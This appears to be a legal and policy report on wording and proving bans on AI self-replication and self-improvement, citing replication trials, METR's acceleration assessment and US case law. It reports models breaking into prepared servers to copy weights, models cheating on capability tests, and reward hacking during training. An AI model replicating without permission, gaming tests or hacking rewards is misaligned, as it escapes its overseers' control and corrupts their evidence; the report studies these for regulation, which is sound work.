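| Air and colleagues, May 2026, open models | Break into a server and start a copy of the same model there | 9 of 47 runs (Qwen3.5-122B), 16 of 48 (Qwen3.6-27B) |
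| Air and colleagues, Anthropic models | Break into a server and start a copy of a Qwen model there | 2 of 36 (Opus 4), 6 of 37 (Opus 4.5), 29 of 36 (Opus 4.6) |
| Air and colleagues, OpenAI models | The same | 0 of 47 (GPT-5), 0 of 85 (GPT-5.1), 12 of 36 (GPT-5.4) |

The Anthropic and OpenAI models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of a Qwen model. None of those runs is self-replication under the Fudan definition, because the copy lacks the functions of the original. But they show that these models could carry out most of the steps if they obtained their weights. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in two hours and 41 minutes, with no help after the initial prompt.

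### Why the results disagree

OpenAI and Google DeepMind saw little sign of replication in their models, while the Fudan team saw a lot of it in weaker ones. The results probably differ largely because the teams defined replication differently. Google DeepMind's tasks included getting access to a commercial cloud service, and OpenAI's included a Bitcoin wallet. The Fudan team supplied a password and a machine ready to receive the copy. Copying files to a prepared machine is ordinary system administration, which is described many times in models' training data. Obtaining a machine without help is harder, and so is keeping it once its owner or the cloud provider notices.

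The scaffolds differed too. The Fudan team's scaffold made the model plan three steps ahead and list what it still lacked. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies did not bring out their models' full ability, but couldn't check because the companies had not published enough detail about their scaffolds.

Air and colleagues made the agents obtain a machine themselves, but the targets were easy. Each had one simple vulnerability, no defensive software, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt also named the server to attack. An agent outside the laboratory would have to find a vulnerable server with a powerful enough GPU, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle to replication on the open internet.

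A replication score can therefore understate what the model could do on the same task with better elicitation, and overstate what it could do on the internet. A statute has to specify the task as well as the budget. A system that starts a second copy on its own machine has created "a running copy of itself", but a legislature is more likely to fear copies that survive on machines they have no permission to use. If so, the clause should refer to a copy "on a machine that no person has made available for the purpose". That wording would cover the break-ins by the Qwen models but not the Fudan trials.

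### What no success in 100 runs shows

Suppose a model fails a replication test 100 times out of 100. Its true success rate could well be zero, but the 95% upper bound is about 3%, because a model with a 3% success rate would still fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, 10,000 comparable attempts by users would produce about 300 copies.

For a large number of failed runs, the upper bound on the success rate is about three divided by that number, so it is much higher for smaller tests. GPT-5's 47 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 6%, and GPT-5.1's 85 failures with up to 3.5%. The 21 systems that never replicated in the 2025 Fudan study had only ten runs each, so any of them might succeed up to about a quarter of the time.

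The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the success rate is the same in each, that the evaluator notices every success, and that later attempts use the same model, tools and kind of target. None of these assumptions is safe once a model is in use. If the test's time limit is too short for the files to transfer, all 100 runs fail for the same reason and together provide little more evidence than a single run. Air and colleagues report that failures at the copying stage typically came from timeouts or from an agent running out of working memory, not from a lack of ability.

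Users also vary their methods and learn from one another. Once someone finds a prompt or scaffold that works and posts it online, nearly all of the next thousand attempts may succeed, and the total could be far above 300. But real servers have defences that the test may lack, and most people who use a model never ask it to replicate, so the 10,000 attempts in the example would correspond to more than 10,000 ordinary conversations.

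More runs would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but an evaluator would need about 30,000 without a success to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. The smaller models in the 2026 tests ran on a GPU that costs $1 to $2 an hour, and each replication took up to an hour. With two GPUs per run, 30,000 hour-long runs would cost between $60,000 and $120,000, which a large developer could easily afford. But most of that money would be better spent on new scaffolds and fine-tuning, because the extra runs would make the estimate more precise for only one set-up, and the larger uncertainty is about set-ups that nobody has tried.

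### How each wording treats a hidden ability

Qwen2.5-72B came out in September 2024, and in December the Fudan team showed that it could copy itself. By then, people had been running the model for about three months with no published evidence that it could do this. Bans on capabilities, behaviours and developer activities would each have applied differently during those months.

A capability-based ban would have covered the model from the day of its release, because the model had the ability whether or not anyone had seen it. But nobody could have enforced the ban against a developer or user without knowing which model to suspect. Thousands of people might have been breaking the law, and they could have found out only by repeating an experiment that nobody had yet published.

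A behaviour-based ban would not have applied during those months unless the model had copied itself in ordinary use and somebody had noticed. This form of ban protects least against abilities that tests have not brought out, and it gives developers an incentive not to look for them.

An activity-based ban would have worked without anyone knowing that the model could copy itself, because a rule against giving an agent its own weights, credentials and computing power without supervision applies whether or not a model has that ability. The MIRI draft's limit on training runs would have stopped the model even earlier. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data, and Alibaba trained this model's 72 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly eight times the draft's top limit.

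Activity-based wording is weak because abilities can arise from work it permits. By the same rule of thumb, a developer could train an existing model of 27 billion parameters on another 60 billion tokens, a great deal of text for teaching one specialised skill, and stay below 10²² FLOP, the point at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. The developer could also give the model a better scaffold without any training. The smallest model to replicate in the Fudan trials runs on a personal computer, so limits on large computing clusters would do little to stop someone from improving such a model at home.

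An activity-based ban has a further advantage for self-improvement. Self-replication can be tested by checking whether a copy starts up and answers, but self-improvement has no equivalent test. An evaluator would have to estimate how much a model could speed up research with tools that may not exist yet. A rule about who may choose the training method for the next large model doesn't depend on that estimate. However, it would still miss a model that acquires the ability during a permitted training run and is then used by someone the rule doesn't cover.

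### Writing the budget into the law

A capability-based ban is much easier to apply if the statute or a regulation sets the elicitation budget. A definition might read:

> "A system is capable of a task if it completes the task at least once in [number] attempts, using any publicly available tools and scaffolding, up to [amount] of computing power, up to [number] hours of expert work, and further training that costs up to [amount]."

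The number of attempts strongly affects the result of a test. Opus 4 succeeded in about 6% of its runs. A model with that success rate would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 95% chance in 47. If the test allowed only ten attempts, chance would largely determine whether such a model was legal, so the regulation should require enough runs to make the outcome predictable.

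Test budgets should reflect what people who might misuse the model could spend, which is often more than evaluators spend. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its study of the length of tasks AI can complete, and less on the others. A company that wants to automate its own research could assign a whole team to the work for a year. A model that only its developer uses may therefore need a larger test budget than one the public can reach only through a restricted interface.

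McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting ability as a curve that shows the score at each level of computing power. A regulator could then read off the score at whatever computing budget the law specifies, and would not have to repeat the tests if the legislature changed that budget. Requiring evaluators to continue until the curve flattens is risky, because on the hacking tasks it had not flattened for any model. Such a rule needs a maximum budget that the regulator can raise as newer models make better use of large budgets.

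A ban can include a safety margin for abilities that the test did not bring out. If a legislature is worried about systems that succeed half the time, and better elicitation can add 30 percentage points, the ban could start at a measured score of 20%. The size of the margin is partly guesswork, because the gaps in the studies range from almost nothing to about 30 points. A wide margin would also ban some systems that could never reach 50%.

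A margin measured in points doesn't help when a model scores zero, as GPT-5 did, so the intermediate steps are more informative. GPT-5 logged in to the target server in 45 of its 47 runs but never produced a working copy. Opus 4.5 started the copied model in 26 of 37 runs, but only six copies answered. A regulation could impose lesser requirements, such as stricter controls and an early retest, on systems that complete most of the stages, and reserve the ban for those that complete them all.

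Retesting is necessary because a model's abilities can change while its weights stay the same. Some of the models in the 2025 Fudan study had been available since June 2024, about nine months before the team published the results. A developer should have to repeat the test when it gives a model a new kind of tool, when a much better public scaffold appears, and otherwise at fixed intervals. The regulator would have to retest models with public weights itself, since the original developer may have lost interest. It could warn people and order hosting sites to remove the files, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

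The drafter could also use the budget to replace "easily" in "can easily be modified to exhibit" with a specific limit on effort. The drafter should then decide how to treat refusals. GPT-5.4 declined the task in 46 of 82 runs. Air and colleagues excluded those runs and reported a success rate of 33%, but counting refusals as failures lowers the rate to 15%. For models with public weights, the test should exclude refusals, because AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove them. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, a refusal might count as a safeguard against outside users, but not against the developer.

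## Proving a violation

Once a statute has set the elicitation budget, an enforcer must still prove that a particular system or company broke the rule. How strong the evidence must be depends on whether the case is criminal, civil or about a licence.

### Standards of proof

In a US criminal case, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt, as the Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970). In most civil cases, including many in which the government seeks a fine, the plaintiff only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. Some civil cases require "clear and convincing" evidence, an intermediate standard. Judges generally refuse to turn these standards into percentages, but the ordinary civil standard amounts to just over 50%, and people who put a number on the criminal one tend to say 90% or more.

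Licensing usually moves the burden of proof to the company. Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, whoever asks for an order generally has to justify it, so an applicant has to show that it qualifies for a licence. US drug law, for example, requires a company to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the applicant doesn't get the licence, even though a prosecutor would lose a case on the same evidence.

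In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. If a law banned models beyond that threshold, this finding would not be enough to convict anyone. A licensing agency could refuse a licence on the same finding, because the company would have to show that its models had not crossed the threshold.

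### What each wording requires

| Wording | Facts to prove | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-based | This version of the system can do the task within the statutory budget, and the accused operated it | Test results, saved weights, expert opinion | The developer and its evaluators, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Behaviour-based | The event happened, this system caused it, and nobody approved it | Server logs, agents' messages, the copy itself | The developer, the cloud provider and any victim |
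| Activity-based | The accused knowingly used AI for a forbidden purpose on a covered project | Code history, experiment records, computing bills, staff testimony | Mostly the developer, though a cloud provider has the bills |

A case about capability depends largely on competing expert evidence. Federal judges may admit such evidence only if it rests on reliable methods, and in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court listed a method's error rate among the factors to consider. Tests of AI capability rarely have a known error rate, because nobody has an independent record of which models have the capability being tested. Developers also update their models, so the version running at the time of the trial may not be the one named in the charge. The prosecution needs the weights from the date of the alleged violation, along with the scaffolding if the charge depends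 on it.

Under a behaviour-based ban on replication, the copy is good evidence. An investigator can compare the copied file's hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anything in the file changes, with the original's. A match identifies the model but not the person running it. If thousands of people run the same public model, the investigator needs account records and server logs to find the right person. Whoever made the copy can also prevent a match by fine-tuning the weights slightly.

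An activity-based ban can depend on simple facts, such as who chose the training method, but most of the records belong to the accused. Anthropic has announced a voluntary rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work are exempt. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company draws the line between capability work and safety work for itself, with nobody outside watching. A prosecutor enforcing a similar statutory rule could subpoena the records, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation. Computing bills would show that the chips were in use during those 14 days, but not what they were used for.

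Staff testimony could fill that gap. A researcher can testify from memory that an agent picked the training method and that nobody reviewed the choice. She is a much weaker witness on how much AI sped up the project, because she never saw it done without AI. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. An experiment that withheld AI from some developers would provide better evidence. METR (2026) ran one, but reported in February that the estimates were becoming unreliable, partly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI.

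### What a test result is worth

Suppose 20% of the systems a regulator examines can do what the law forbids. A test catches 80% of those systems and wrongly flags 10% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same for any test.

| Out of 100 systems | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not able | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

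The test flags 24 systems, of which 16 are able, so a system that tests positive has a 67% chance of being able. It clears 76, of which four are able, so a system that tests negative has about a 5% chance of being able.

The 67% figure would meet the ordinary civil standard if a court accepted all the assumptions, and it would normally be enough for a search warrant. It would not meet the criminal standard, and probably not the "clear and convincing" one, because a third of the companies charged on this evidence would be innocent. The 5% figure gives an enforcer almost no evidence against the company. A licence applicant could use it to show that its system probably lacks the capability, but a legislature that fears an irreversible event might reasonably refuse to license a system with a one-in-19 chance of being able to cause one.

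A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two positive results would raise the chance to 94%, and two negative ones would lower it to about 1%. In practice the errors overlap, because two testers who use similar scaffolds will miss the same abilities.

The 20% starting figure is the weakest part of the calculation in court. If only 5% of systems are able, a positive result means a 30% chance that the tested system is able, which fails even the civil standard. If half are able, the chance rises to 89%. A defendant would object to any starting figure, because it reflects what other companies' systems can do.

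False positives are mainly a problem for tests of self-improvement, because testers have to infer that ability from shorter tasks. If witnesses see a system start a working copy of itself on a second machine, the only doubt about self-replication is whether the test matched the wording of the law.

### When a model cheats on the test

A scoring rule can greatly change a model's measured capability. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In 2026, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

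The horizon is lower if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and higher if they count as successes. If a ban applied to systems with a horizon of 40 hours (a working week) or more, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal by the lowest figure and illegal by the other two. More runs would not settle the case, because the disagreement is about how to count the runs with cheating.

If the rule counts cheating as failure, a model that cheats often gets a low score and stays legal, so its developer has less reason to train it not to cheat. A better rule would have the tester close the loophole and run the task again, and would treat the result as undecided if the model kept finding new loopholes. In a replication test, the original agent could fake a reply from its supposed copy, so the rule should require the tester to inspect the second machine.

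### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest public evidence about acceleration at a single company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and headcount, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

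METR relied partly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one number. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

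METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It tentatively estimated that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

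A defence expert might instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress across the field had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of these models. But developers began releasing them in 2024, so their arrival doesn't easily explain an acceleration at Anthropic that began around October 2025.

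METR acknowledged that its estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, causes other than AI may have mattered more than METR thought, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness. Lorica reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

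### Whether a doubling proves that a system "greatly accelerates" research

S. 5493 would ban any system with the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research and development. METR measured a whole company, Anthropic, where many people used several models over the year in question. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. A prosecutor would have to name one system and show that it had the forbidden capacity on the date in the charge.

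The bill also doesn't specify how much acceleration counts as great. The table gives rough judgements, based on METR's figures, of how a case might go if the bill set a threshold.

| Overall speed-up required | Civil standard | Criminal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | Probably met | Possibly met, with the unpublished evidence |
| 1.5 times | Probably met | Doubtful, since METR finds 1.3 plausible |
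| 2 times | Close to even | Not met |
| 3 times | Not met | Not met |

The third row reflects the uncertainty in METR's headline finding of a doubling. If the best estimate is about two, the true figure is roughly as likely to be below two as above it. A violation is harder to prove if the law counts only the part of the speedup caused by AI. If the rate doubled overall and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to only 1.8 times the old one.

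A prosecutor could look for a larger number with a different measure. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code was of similar quality, though some of his colleagues disagreed. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees put the gain from its newest model at up to 12 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the whole company. The bill does not specify whether a court should measure what individual researchers produce or how fast the models improve.

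METR's findings would help the defence answer a charge that a system can "automate" research, if the court reads that word narrowly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR understood AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Interviewees described "signs of life" that this could happen soon, but those signs do not prove that the system can already do it.

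The published report could not support a conviction by itself, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A court could order Anthropic to produce the material and limit who saw it. But METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its own team did not fully agree, so a defence lawyer would call the dissenters as witnesses.

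### Anthropic's own measure

In September 2026, about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. But in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic was applying a stricter definition than METR. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company's policy defines a doubling as two years of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year. Under the policy, Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration.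 For its definition of a doubling, METR compared the company's pace with its earlier rate, and it estimated AI's contribution separately.

The choice of baseline alone can change the answer. Suppose a company's models gained an average of 15 points a year before AI contributed much, with a best stretch of 18 points a year, and now gain 30. The current pace is twice the earlier average but only about 1.7 times the pace of the best stretch.

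METR also had later data, including scores from models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae reports that this explains why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. A criminal conviction shouldn't depend on whether the number was 1.97 or 2.03, and a company shouldn't be able to use that difference to claim that its research has barely changed.

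On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that the statements are consistent, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

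US courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it, so a prosecutor would certainly use the filing. It would do little to prove what a particular model could do on a particular day, but it would be much better evidence of the mental element, because Anthropic could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk after the filing date. For earlier dates, the filing may help the company, because Anthropic disclosed that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

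### Making a violation easier to prove

A legislature can require a developer to prove that its system is safe, most simply by banning operation without a licence. The prosecution then has to prove only that the company operated a covered system without a licence, and the licensing agency has the difficult task of judging what the system can do. The drawback is that an honest developer may be unable to prove that its system is safe. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. If Anthropic had submitted that report in a licence application, the agency could have refused the licence even if the models were harmless. The rule also favours large companies, which can afford more tests and better lawyers.

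Presumptions can help with facts that only the developer knows. If a company has no record of who chose a training method, for example, the law could presume that an AI system chose it. Civil courts can usually apply such a presumption if it is reasonable and the company may rebut it. In criminal cases, judges may not tell jurors that they must presume intent (*Sandstrom v. Montana*, 1979), but a jury may draw a rational inference if it remains free not to (*County Court of Ulster County v. Allen*, 1979). In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court also allowed legislatures to make some facts a defence for the accused to prove, provided that the prosecution still proves every element of the offence. Human approval of a copy would work well as such a defence, since a company that gave approval should have a record of it.

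These rules work better if the law specifies which records a company must keep. For the clauses in this report, those records would include dated copies of the weights, test results, the permissions given to agents and the reasons for each major training decision. Companies in the United States have no privilege against self-incrimination, so they can't withhold the records on that ground. But the records, particularly the weights, are expensive to store and valuable to thieves. If an AI system writes or summarises the records, the regulator would also need the underlying logs, because a summary may leave out the AI's own mistakes. Penalties for missing records should be large enough that a company can't save money by losing them.

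The law could include a safe harbour that exempts developers from criminal charges if they ran the prescribed tests in good faith, reported the results and acted on them, even if the model later turned out to have a forbidden ability. This would remove much of the incentive to avoid testing for such abilities. It would also encourage developers to run only the prescribed tests, so the protection should lapse when the regulator updates the tests or the developer learns something that casts doubt on them.

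Whistleblower protection is particularly important for an activity-based ban, because staff may be the only people who know that a project labelled "infrastructure" is training research. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so its staff already have the protection US law gives employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. That protection would not clearly cover an employee who reported a breach of an AI ban if the breach misled no investor. A new law should let employees give confidential technical details to the regulator despite any non-disclosure agreement. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, however, and investigating them could expose trade secrets. Prosecutors can't usually rely on an anonymous source at trial, so such a report is most useful for finding documents that prove the same thing.

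S. 5493's recklessness standard does not require prosecutors to prove that anyone wanted the forbidden result. The evidence would be the warnings managers received and what they did next. A drafter could instead choose the narrower standard of wilful blindness, which under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) requires that a person believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. This gives more protection to engineers who were merely careless, but a manager who thought there was a 30% chance that a model could replicate and released it anyway would not be liable.

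### Fair notice

The constitutional objection to terms such as "greatly accelerate" is that they don't give the fair notice due process requires. The Supreme Court has struck down criminal laws with similar problems. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the statute made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), contractors faced penalties for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". The Court found that neither the rate nor the area was clear enough. "Greatly accelerate" arguably has both defects, because it specifies neither an amount nor a baseline.

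Prosecutors would cite in reply *Nash v. United States* (1913), in which the Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law. Justice Holmes wrote that a person's fate under the law often depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree. That is a good answer where people roughly agree on what is normal, as they do with dangerous driving. Antitrust also had a long common-law history by 1913. The acceleration of AI research has no comparable history, and the specialists who study it disagree about what to measure.

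In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court said that a law is vague when it leaves unclear what fact must be proved, not when that fact is sometimes hard to prove. A ban on systems able to start a separate working copy within a stated budget may be hard to enforce, but it specifies a definite fact, unlike a ban on systems that "greatly accelerate" research.

The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is weaker still if a prosecutor may use it to add traits to the bill's list. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that increased sentences for people whose earlier crimes presented a "serious potential risk" of injury. The Court struck the provision down because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. It did not object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. Asking a jury to decide whether an unlisted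 trait "could lead to" superintelligence would be closer to the guesswork in *Johnson*.

The objection has less force outside criminal law. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation and civil penalties, partly because businesses can ask the regulator what a rule means. It added that a requirement of knowledge can make a law less vague. Recklessness may help in the same way, but it can't supply a missing definition. A licensing agency could therefore start with "greatly accelerate" and explain the phrase through published rulings. A criminal clause needs the detail in its text:

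> "A system greatly accelerates research if its use at least doubles the developer's rate of progress on [named index], compared with the developer's average rate from [date] to [date]."

With this wording, a company would know which number to calculate, which resolves most of the vagueness objection. But the number would be no easier to prove, and given METR's evidence, a prosecutor who charged Anthropic under this wording would probably still lose.

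## Stepping in before harm is done

Even a prosecutor with a strong case would usually reach court long after the developer had trained and used the model. That delay is tolerable if society can absorb the harm and the conviction deters the next offender, but it is much less tolerable if nobody can undo the harm from the first violation. A drafter therefore has to decide when authorities can intervene, as well as what to forbid.

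### Prevention, act-based sanctions and harm-based sanctions

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) distinguishes three times when the law can intervene. The authorities can prevent an act, for example by refusing to let a company operate a nuclear power plant. They can punish an act whether or not it causes harm, for example by fining a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or they can impose a sanction only after harm occurs, as courts do after a car accident.

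The three ways of wording a ban don't correspond exactly to different times for stepping in. An activity-based ban punishes an act, but it becomes preventive if the developer needs approval first. A capability-based ban can also apply before harm, but only once there is a system to test. A behaviour-based ban applies only after an event, but the event may not have hurt anyone yet. If a copy starts running on a rented server and the authority hears about it quickly, someone may still be able to switch it off.

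The main argument for acting early is that the threat of paying damages deters only people who could pay them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is named for cases where the damages exceed what the defendant can pay. In Shavell's 2003 example, an act is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the person shouldn't do it. If the law waits for the harm, the threat works only if the person has at least 500 to lose, because 10% of 500 is 50. If the law penalises the act itself with certainty, having 50 to lose is enough.

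The same problem can arise for a very rich company if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would earn a company $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss from liability is only $10 billion, and the project still looks profitable. Liability would deter the company only if it had more than $5 trillion to lose. A fine of just over $50 billion for starting without approval would deter it at its current size, if the fine were sure to be imposed.

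When harm would be irreversible, there is a stronger case for acting early, even if the defendant can pay. Courts normally order people to repair damage or pay for it, and neither would remove a self-copying system that had spread to unknown machines. Legislators would also have no chance to learn from the event and do better next time. A regulator who halts a training run by mistake can let it resume a month later, but the delay may also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient whom an earlier discovery would have saved.

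Acting early also stops many projects that would have done no harm. In the example, 99 out of 100 projects would never cause the feared damage, but a ban would stop all 100. Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, find in a simple model that sanctions on acts and sanctions on harm deter equally well, but that sanctions on acts punish more people. The two kinds of sanction no longer deter equally well when offenders can't pay for the harm, which is the case that matters here. Even so, a six-month delay that lost society $20 billion in benefits would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can currently measure that reduction nearly precisely enough.

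Shavell's main reason for waiting until harm occurs is the regulator's ignorance. If a company knows much more than the state about how dangerous its activity is, harm gives the state evidence it lacks. AI developers know more about their models than governments, but sometimes they don't know enough either. In its September 2026 assessment of that summer's security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not indicated misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Leaving the decision to a developer in that position doesn't mean that someone better informed will make it.

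Regulators often deal with gaps in their knowledge by limiting rules to things they can easily judge and check. Shavell points out that they require hotels to have sprinklers but don't usually regulate how much wood a hotel keeps in the basement. Similarly, the size of an AI training run is easier to judge and check than the details of a research method.

### From research plan to first incident

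| Stage | Ban that can first apply | What the authority must know by then |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan | Activity-based, if developers need approval for their plans | The planned computing power, and which decisions AI will make |
| Training run | Activity-based, without an approval requirement | The size of the run, and who chose the training method |
| Intermediate checkpoint | Capability-based | How the partly trained model performs in tests |
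| Internal use | Behaviour-based, in most cases | What the company's agents have done |
| Release | Any ban tied to release | That outsiders can use the model |
| First incident | Any ban that requires harm | What happened, and which system caused it |

Developers usually save many copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An inspector can test a checkpoint for a forbidden ability, but a model that passes an early test may still gain the ability later in training. Requiring the model to pass a test at each stage before the developer may continue would help.

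Behaviour can also appear during training, before the developer uses the model internally. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, often with tools, and the developer's software reinforces whatever scored well. In February 2026, Anthropic saw its Mythos Preview model finding ways to earn rewards without completing its tasks. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A behaviour-based ban could apply at that stage, but the authority would need a reporting rule that covers training as well as finished models.

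Release is a late point to intervene in self-improvement, because a company can use a model to build its successor before any customer sees it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that, in the near term, dangerous opportunities for sabotage are most likely inside AI companies, where a system could manipulate how its successors are trained. If a regulator blocks a model's release after the model has spent five months helping to design the next one, the company loses sales but keeps the new design.

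### The effect of a nine-month proceeding

Suppose the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, and a regulator takes nine months to obtain a final order. In that time the length grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, so if the best models could handle 20-hour tasks when the case began, they can handle 95-hour tasks when it ends. By then, the developer may have replaced the model named in the order.

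The four-month doubling time is only an estimate. Over nine months, a seven-month doubling time would multiply task length by 2.4, and a three-month one would multiply it by 8. Task length is also a poor measure of danger. A model that can work for five times as long isn't five times as dangerous, and one that is very good at a short task, such as breaking into servers, may be more dangerous than a model with a longer horizon. Safeguards may also improve during the nine months. Even so, the calculation shows why an authority needs temporary powers while a case continues, and why a final order should extend to models developed with the help of the one it names.

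### Licences, injunctions and orders to stop

If a company needs a licence to operate a model, the burden of a slow review shifts to the company, which must wait until the regulator has finished. Rivals with licences can carry on, so a slow agency can distort competition without making anyone safer. The Sanders and Casar bill would require government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models and separate approval to deploy them, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) explains.

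Approval before training allows the earliest intervention, but the regulator sees only a plan. It can check the planned computing power, the security arrangements and who will make which decisions. It has to guess the finished model's abilities from those of earlier models. That guess will sometimes be badly wrong, so approval should be conditional on later tests.

Limits on computing power don't require such a guess. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same top limit as the later MIRI draft, and regulating those above 10²¹. States would review the limits at least once a year to keep up with better methods. They would also prepare and regularly rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run before or immediately after it crosses the limit. Rehearsals would be useful under any ban, because officials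 will struggle to stop a run if they don't know which data centre to call.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Shavell thinks injunctions may work best against a firm that could cause great harm but has few assets. In US federal courts, a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show, among other things, that it is likely to win the case and to suffer irreparable harm without the order (*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, 2008). Irreparable harm would be fairly easy to show if a copy of an AI system were about to spread to outside machines. Showing that the case is likely to succeed raises all the problems of proving a violation, with less time to solve them. An injunction is therefore better suited to a clear breach, such as training without a licence, than to a dispute over what a model can do.

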